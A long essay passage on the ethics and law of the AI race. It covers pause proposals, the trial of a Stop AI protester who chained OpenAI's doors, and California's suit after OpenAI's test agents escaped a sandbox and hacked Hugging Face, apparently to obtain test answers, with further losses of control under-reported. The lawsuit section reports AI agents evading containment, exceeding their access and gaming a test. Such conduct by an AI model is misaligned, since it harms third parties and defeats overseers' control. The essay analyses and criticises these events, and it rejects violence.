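Geoffrey Irving describes a further option in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company could stop its research into more capable models, move the staff to safety work and products, and start again if nobody else followed. This answers much of Alexander's worry, because the company would not permanently leave the field to careless rivals. Irving acknowledges that a company would find it difficult to promise such a pause in advance, since it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether others were responding. Still, the proposal makes it harder to claim that the only choices are to race or surrender.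 *Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, makes a related argument about self-interest, that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the release of its next model by six weeks, and that Amodei said the delay could be longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) instead describes a delay in training, which would slow the race more directly. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. The rise is some evidence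 that competition leaves more room for caution than a plea of pressure would suggest, though investors' reaction to a six-week delay doesn't show that Anthropic could survive a long pause.

### Why an excuse cannot license continuing

An excuse responds to blame for something a person has already done. A safety policy guides what a company does next, so excuses do not belong in it. For the same reason, Fletcher assigned excuses to the rules for judges.

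Suppose the directors of an AI company learn that staying in the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 11%. Even if they expect people to sympathize because the pressure on them is enormous, that sympathy would not make the risk permissible, and counting on an excuse weakens it, as Fletcher noted. The directors would also have had time to think, whereas Erdemović had to decide under threat of being shot. Anthropic had time too, since it revised its policy after more than two years of experience with it and has amended it four times since.

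A mistaken belief also cannot justify a plan. A company that reasonably believed the figure was 9% may have an excuse for everything it did before it learned the truth, but it must then change course, even if that is as expensive as it would have been at the start. It also has a duty to keep looking for evidence that it is wrong, because it is exposing people to the danger the whole time. If it avoids studies that might give unwelcome results, its ignorance soon stops being reasonable.

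So a company that plans to continue needs a justification, and it should say in advance what would defeat that justification. Amodei comes close in the second essay, where he says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But this is the wrong condition for a lesser-evil argument, because it might be possible to build AI safely even if Anthropic was making a catastrophe more likely by speeding up its rivals. A better rule would require Anthropic to stop once it had good evidence that pausing or leaving the field would make the world safer than continuing would. Its Risk Reports must already contain much of the analysis needed to apply such a rule, but Anthropic has not promised to stop if that analysis shows that stopping would be safer.

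## The OpenAI blockade trial: resistance to an AI company's risk

Some people who expect AI companies to keep racing have tried to stop them in person. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group from the San Francisco Bay Area, chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. The group protests nonviolently for a permanent international ban on developing AI because it thinks that developing AI will probably lead to human extinction. One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years.

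OpenAI called 911. The San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* gives the prosecution's account of what followed. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chains off the door.

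Kaufmyn planned to plead necessity, as she explained in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defence wanted supporting evidence from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has said that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". An investigator from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena on stage after several failed attempts to reach him through the company, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued.

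In June 2026 a jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of the constitutional right to free speech. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports a sentence of 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Begert also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August, apparently the first person to do so for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

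### Whether the jury considered necessity

Neither the District Attorney's press release nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions whether Begert let the jury consider necessity, and the other evidence is indirect. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. His testimony would have been relevant to necessity, but the defence could also have used it to explain what Kaufmyn intended. A summary above ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law. The jurors may have weighed the plea, or a journalist may just have described the conviction that way.

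If Begert kept the necessity plea from the jury, the verdict establishes only that Kaufmyn did what the charges described, which she and her co-defendants had admitted before the trial. If he allowed it, the jurors rejected it, but nobody knows on what ground. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end", but the jury could have rejected that notion only if it had considered necessity.

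### California's test

Gazetteer SF describes necessity as a defence that "excuses" illegal conduct. When Stop AI announced an earlier trial over its 2024 blockades, it said it would argue that "our actions were justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". "Justified" fits better here, because the group claims to have done the right thing and California's necessity test compares the danger avoided with the danger created.

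California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that every element of the defence is more likely than not true. She must have acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else, had no adequate legal alternative, and created no greater danger than the one she avoided. She must have reasonably believed the act was necessary, and must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. A judge may keep the defence from the jury if any element lacks substantial evidence.

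Before the trial, Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. A prosecutor can answer that nothing OpenAI was doing that Saturday was about to kill anyone. The best reply comes from Guido Reichstadter, who locked the chain. He compared the companies to people pushing humanity towards a cliff when no one knows how close the edge is. The last chance to prevent a disaster may come well before it happens, as it does for the kidnapper's captive in Robinson's example. But someone with a year to act can usually act lawfully, which the captive could not do.

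The requirement of no adequate legal alternative is therefore the hardest for Kaufmyn to meet. The police offered her one a few feet away. She could also have lobbied legislators, as Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI does for a living. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, he says that most people he meets in Congress have not heard about the danger and are often very concerned, which suggests nobody had exhausted persuasion. Public authorities can also sue, as California sued OpenAI in November 2026 (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

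Kaufmyn could reply that a remedy is not adequate if it comes too late. California sued 21 months after the blockade, and only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. The point about speed is fair, but she weakened it after the sentencing when she told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

She has a much better case on the danger the blockade created. The offices were closed that day and the protesters hurt nobody. Any risk they created was tiny beside human extinction, though a prosecutor might say that a chained door can trap people in a fire or delay an ambulance. But the law compares the danger created with the danger avoided, and obstructing a closed office for a few hours probably avoided no danger.

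The same difficulty arises with the requirement of a reasonable belief. Kaufmyn's fear of AI was sincere, and many experts share it. Stop AI often cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 20%. But a reasonable person would also have to believe that chaining the door was necessary to prevent this. Reichstadter explained the blockades by saying they had "gotten attention around the world". He had defended an earlier protest in similar terms, saying "Civil resistance works" in a video quoted in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). On that theory, the blockade reduces the danger only by persuading other people to act. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court refused the defence to protesters whose acts could work only in this way. Although the decision does not bind California's courts, its reasoning is hard to refute.

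Kaufmyn did not contribute to the emergency. OpenAI would have more trouble satisfying this element if it ever based a necessity defense on a race it had helped to start.

### A pipeline in Washington State

A climate protester had more success with the same plea. In October 2016 Kenneth Ward cut his way into a pipeline site in Washington State and closed a valve, stopping the flow of oil from Canadian tar sands. The trial judge refused to let him argue necessity. One jury failed to agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction because he should have been allowed to present the defence to a jury. Ward had offered evidence of the harm from climate change, of about forty years of environmental work that had mostly failed, and of earlier civil disobedience that had succeeded.

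The court decided only that a jury should hear the plea, not that Ward was justified. The comparison still helps Kaufmyn on one point, because the judges were willing to treat a long record of failure as evidence that lawful methods were inadequate. It helps her less on the facts, because Ward stopped some oil, while Kaufmyn chained a building where nobody was due at work. By early 2025, campaigners had also spent far less time asking governments to restrain AI than Ward had spent on the climate.

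The ruling also did not guide other cases for long. In 2021 Washington's Supreme Court refused the defence to George Taylor, a pastor who had blocked coal and oil trains in Spokane, because he had reasonable legal alternatives. If every citizen can vote, campaign and petition, that approach denies the defence to almost all political protesters. It seems too strict when the danger will arrive before the next election, but a court cannot easily tell when that is so.

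Prosecutors also have reason to resist the plea because the law has to treat causes alike. American courts have repeatedly refused the necessity defence to people who blocked abortion clinics and who also believed they were saving lives. In the same summer that Kaufmyn went to jail, a San Francisco judge gave jail time and fines to seven people who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge over the war between Israel and Hamas (Kafton, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence*). If sincere fear and a few sympathetic experts were enough to establish necessity, anyone who feared a vaccine could lawfully chain the doors of the company that made it.

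### If OpenAI is justified, excused or neither

Whether anyone may obstruct OpenAI also depends on whether OpenAI's own conduct is justified. Suppose it is, because OpenAI's presence lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. A protester then has no wrong to prevent. The villagers who fired on a justified bomber were protecting themselves, but a protester who closed OpenAI would increase the danger to everyone, including herself. Her complaint would be stronger if the justification rested on benefits to other people, such as cures for diseases she doesn't have. Even then, unlike the villagers, she would have time to go to a court or a legislature.

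If OpenAI is making the world more dangerous but reasonably believes the opposite, it has only an excuse, so the people it endangers may try to prevent the wrong, as the woman in Fletcher's elevator may. But the limits on resistance still apply. The harm is uncertain and not imminent, and courts, regulators and lawful protest are still available, so protesters have a good reason to act but no right to use force.

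If OpenAI has neither a justification nor an excuse, it deserves condemnation and perhaps punishment. It also has weaker grounds to complain about the harm resistance does to it, such as a morning's lost work. But its guilt does not make the catastrophe more imminent or make chaining a door more likely to prevent it.

| Form of resistance | OpenAI is justified | OpenAI is excused | OpenAI is neither |
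|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and refusal to cooperate | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Openly breaking a minor law and accepting the penalty | Hard to defend | Sometimes morally defensible | Easier to defend |
| Violence against the company or its staff | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

### Refusal and civil disobedience

Nobody needs a justification for criticising OpenAI, marching past its offices, cancelling a subscription or turning down a job there, because there is no general reason against these things. Critics may be mistaken about the company, but they don't wrong it by criticising it. Reichstadter's most drastic lawful protest was a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, quotes Reichstadter's complaint that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". He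 ended the strike after thirty days, without a response from Dario Amodei.

Civil disobedience needs defending because it breaks the law. The philosopher John Rawls defined it in 1971 as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. He thought that willingness to accept the legal consequences showed respect for the law as a whole. Kaufmyn's conduct fits this description well. She acted openly, hurt nobody, and said before the trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences". She could also plead necessity without contradicting herself, since a person can believe she did right, say so in court and still serve the sentence if the jury disagrees.

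Reichstadter is a harder case. In December 2025 police arrested him outside OpenAI's headquarters for allegedly defying a court order to stay away. If he kept returning despite the order, he was closer to trying to stop the company by himself, though he too said he would go to jail for his beliefs.

The moral case for Kaufmyn's blockade is stronger than the legal one. Berman pointed out that the law sometimes condemns conduct that morality permits, and a brief, harmless trespass could be a fair way to make people listen to a warning about their own deaths. The prosecution's answer is that she could have given the same warning from the sidewalk. She can respond that few people would have noticed. When Stop AI held a press conference on the day she was due in court, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend, whereas her imprisonment made news in Britain and Israel. That is some evidence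 that breaking the law drew attention, though the punishment drew most of it, and the people who noticed did not necessarily agree with her.

Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemns the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group and urges the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. Seven days in jail was not severe, since Kaufmyn could have received up to a year, but a fine alone would have been enough to punish the trespass. The case for some penalty is that without one, protesters would face no consequences for a blockade and a company could expect one every week. Other activists do not seem to have been deterred. In the week before Kaufmyn went to jail, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming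 OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

### Why none of this supports violence

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. An hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning of human extinction. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI and a separate group, Pause AI, both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

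David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Stop AI's press conference, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was calling for nonviolent action, and his comparison would not justify violence as self-defence. Shooting a gunman stops him from firing, but if someone injured an OpenAI executive or engineer, the company would replace them and its rivals would carry on. Most of the company's staff also have little control over the danger, and a fire at someone's home endangers relatives and neighbours who have none. A government that decided the work was too dangerous could order the company to stop without hurting anyone.

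An appeal to expected deaths doesn't justify violence, because nobody can say whether an attack would raise or lower the risk of extinction, let alone by how much. With eight billion people alive, an attack that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives. But after the firebombing, some people blamed everyone who warns that AI could cause extinction, and that kind of reaction makes it harder to pass laws against the danger. If the backlash raised the chance of extinction by two in a million, the attack would cause 8,000 more expected deaths than it prevented. The same reasoning would also allow someone who expects AI to cure most diseases to attack the protesters for delaying it.

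In November 2025, Stop AI had to apply its commitment to nonviolence to its co-founder Sam Kirchner. He had allegedly assaulted another member, and the group feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. It announced this publicly, although Kirchner was one of Kaufmyn's co-defendants and the news was bound to damage the group shortly before their trial.

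## California v. OpenAI: compensation and condemnation of an AI company

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's AI agents broke into another company's computers. The state asked the court to fine OpenAI, make it give up its profits and order it to stop the conduct at issue.

Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had weakened the safeguards that normally make its models refuse to hack. It meant to keep the agents inside a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from the internet. They got out and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigation indicated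 the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the agents, which were inside for roughly two and a half days.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI admitted five days later that its models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

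### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office sues under two laws in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights shared by a whole community, which the state says include the safe use of computers.

The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it watched such tests constantly, yet ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to EconoTimes, the complaint alleges earlier incidents in May and June, when agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software,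 and made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. California also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. No court has ruled on these allegations.

California seeks an order to end the unlawful practices and the nuisance, and a penalty of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. It has not asked for damages for Hugging Face. Florida did ask for damages when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, on claims including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

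OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, and said that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its tests of unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*).

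Pusateri's remark about other labs resembles the plea from competition, but he did not claim that rivals had forced OpenAI to run the tests. If every lab has trouble containing its agents, that is evidence that containment is difficult, but also that every lab had reason to be careful.

OpenAI could make a better argument. Someone has to find out what dangerous models can do before the public gets them, and a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could. That may justify the tests, but only if OpenAI had no safer way to run them. It has since built more isolated test environments and tightened restrictions on internet access, which suggests that it did. (California's rules of evidence generally stop a court from treating later precautions as proof of fault, but the public may draw its own conclusions.)

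OpenAI might instead claim that it made a reasonable mistake about how secure the sandbox was. TechSpot reports that some security researchers blamed the break-in on a misconfigured test environment, which would make it an ordinary human error. People usually forgive such an error once, but it is much harder to forgive if agents had already been escaping for two months.

### What each remedy presupposes

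Compensation is for losses that it would be unfair to leave with the people who suffered them. Given *Vincent* and *McGuire*, OpenAI would probably owe compensation whether its conduct was justified or excused. California says that Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks of full-time work to repair the damage (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*). Hugging Face had no part in the tests, so there is no good reason for it to pay for them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million of computing power instead of cash, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. That is probably far more than the two weeks of work cost, so most of it would be a contribution to preventing future attacks.

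Whether OpenAI should surrender its profits depends on whether it was justified or only excused. The shipping company in *Vincent* could keep its gain because it was entitled to stay at the dock, but an excused company has no such entitlement. Someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle must give it back, even though they aren't to blame. Likewise, if OpenAI had only an excuse, it should give up what it gained from the unsafe tests, such as the money it saved by not building a better sandbox. Customers who paid because of false statements about safety have a separate claim, since a good reason for running a test is not a reason to mislead people about it.

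A penalty meant as punishment presupposes blame, so a full excuse should rule it out and a partial excuse should reduce it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, however, the state need not prove that OpenAI intended any harm, so a court could fine a company that was not to blame. An excuse could still reduce the fine, because the judge must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was when setting the amount. A justification could defeat the claim of unfairness altogether, because one test Californian courts use weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

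The amount also depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. Counting the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face instead would raise the maximum to $88 million. For misleading statements, California courts have sometimes counted every person misled, which could produce a far larger sum. These totals vary so much that the public could learn little from the penalty alone about how much OpenAI was to blame.

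A court grants an injunction, or order to stop, because continuing would be wrong, whether or not anyone was to blame for starting. A defendant can therefore resist one with a justification but not with an excuse. Courts sometimes apply a similar idea to nuisances. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant go on covering its neighbours with dust if it paid them for the permanent loss in value of their land, because closing the plant would have cost far more. A dissenting judge objected that this licensed a continuing wrong. His objection would be stronger if a court let an AI company go on endangering people's lives, because money can't compensate people for being killed.

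Public findings are compatible with every plea, though their content depends on the plea. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the break-in (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Such reports are useful, but a company that volunteers information can choose what to leave out. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents, the public needs findings from a body that can demand documents.

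| Remedy | If OpenAI was justified | If OpenAI had a full excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Usually owed | Usually owed |
| Surrender of profits from the tests | No | Yes |
| Penalty as punishment | No | No |
| Order to stop | No, but a court could require safer methods | Yes |
| Public findings | The tests were permissible | The tests were wrong, but OpenAI was not to blame |

### Paying before the catastrophe

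OpenAI can easily afford two weeks of Hugging Face's staff time, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth $1 trillion and its work has a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk would cost the company twice what it saved in expected liability, even though it would prevent expected damage worth 25 times its cost. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, and the company's expected liability would be zero.

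A company that claims it may impose a risk as long as it pays for the harm must therefore arrange the payment before it imposes the risk. The United States already requires this of nuclear power stations under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator has to buy about $500 million of private insurance for a reactor. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that they owe nothing, and Congress must decide what to do. The shared payment gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors, a reason that AI companies in a race mostly lack.

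Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, even if they were not at fault, and would have to carry insurance for this liability. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist and colleagues, whose start-up insures AI systems, expect insurers to demand standards and audits, much as fire insurers did for buildings.

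Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) deals with catastrophes too large for any insurer. He proposes that the government cover them and charge each developer a fee that rises with the risk it creates. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the risk under a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research.

Gabriel Weil would use the courts instead. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a company should pay extra damages when its AI causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe. To use invented figures again, suppose a series of tests has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. The tests will probably also cause ten minor incidents. Charging the company $100 million for each incident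 would make it pay the expected cost of the catastrophe while it still has the money. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like the kind of incident Weil has in mind.

Weil calls these payments punitive damages but would not require proof of malice or recklessness. They are really a charge for the risk, so an excused company should have to pay them too.

One objection to all these schemes is that nobody knows how to price the risk. Insurers normally rely on records of past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Trout's survey would not need records of past losses, but experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from well under 1% to more than 50%, and the fee would vary just as widely.

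Insurers may also do less to prevent accidents than these proposals assume. In "The Limits of Regulation by Insurance" (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that people overestimate how well insurers regulate their customers' conduct. An insurer can protect itself without reducing the danger, by charging more, limiting its payments or refusing coverage.

The biggest difficulty is that no one could pay the full price. The company in the earlier example, which raises the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, would cause an expected 16 million deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate the company would owe about $208 trillion, considerably more than the world produces in a year, and even a tenth of that would bankrupt it. Charging the full price would therefore amount to a ban, while charging much less would leave most of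 the expected harm uncompensated. Most of the people put at risk live outside the United States and would receive nothing from a fee paid to its government.

Insurance is a good way to cover break-ins, power cuts and other damage that money can repair, and the government should require it. If an AI company killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect compensation. A levy on that risk is therefore useful only if it makes companies more careful or pays for prevention, and paying it cannot make an unjustified risk permissible.

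California's nuisance claim could lead to preventive payments of this kind. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order that three paint companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from older houses, so that it would not poison the children living there. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A fund that helped other organisations strengthen their security would partly answer that objection, though making the experiments safe would answer it better.

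### Condemning an excused company

Suppose a public inquiry decided that OpenAI had a full excuse because it had good evidence that its sandbox was secure. The inquiry should still state that OpenAI had exposed others to a danger it had no right to impose, and that it must stop running tests that way. But it should not accuse the company of greed or indifference.

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, made both kinds of criticism. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI built dangerous models, tested them without adequate controls and failed to contain them. All of that could be true of a company with a full excuse. He also said that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, and he would have to withdraw that criticism if OpenAI had a full excuse. Whether or not it had one, he was right to "reject the notion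 that we can pass off the blame to machines", because people decided to run the tests.

A coalition of states complained of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. Inability and unwillingness deserve different responses, because a company that could make its tests safe but won't is to blame for the danger, while one that tried and failed may have an excuse for what has already happened. But a company that knows it cannot contain its agents has no excuse for continuing to test them.

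Delangue said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but a company can be at fault without malicious intent, just as a driver is at fault if he hits a cyclist while looking at his phone.

If competition partly excused OpenAI, the blame it escaped would not necessarily pass to its rivals. Two companies can each be fully to blame for racing, and blaming one more does not automatically mean blaming the other less. Compensation, however, has to be divided into shares that add up to the loss. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), for example, California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother took sue several manufacturers, each for a share based on its sales, because she could not tell which of them had made the pills.

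A rival that cuts its safety precautions is to blame for the danger it creates and, to some extent, for the pressure it predictably puts on others. But unlike Gojković, who threatened Erdemović, it has not threatened anyone, so it takes over much less of the blame for what others do. OpenAI also had some freedom to slow down. In August it said that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports California's claim that OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. The pause was short, but it did not ruin OpenAI.

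Investors' blame depends on what they knew and what they could change. A large shareholder who knows the danger and still presses the directors to release models faster shares the blame for the result. Someone whose pension fund owns a few shares bears almost no blame, though it is fair for those shares to lose value if the company has to pay.

Governments could have removed much of the competitive pressure by setting the same rules for everyone. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans before training them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it focused on a model's size instead of how people would use it. A weaker law from 2025 requires companies to report some safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody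 was hurt at Hugging Face. KQED notes that Bonta's office also made an agreement with OpenAI related to its change into a for-profit company.

This gives California some of the responsibility and makes its condemnation slightly awkward. It does not affect the complaints of Hugging Face or the people who run RubyGems, because they had no power to regulate anyone. It also doesn't help OpenAI much, because the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and argued that the federal government should make the rules. If a company had supported binding rules and the state had refused to adopt them, the state would deserve more of the blame for the race and the company less, but the company would still have to stop any tests it could not make safe.
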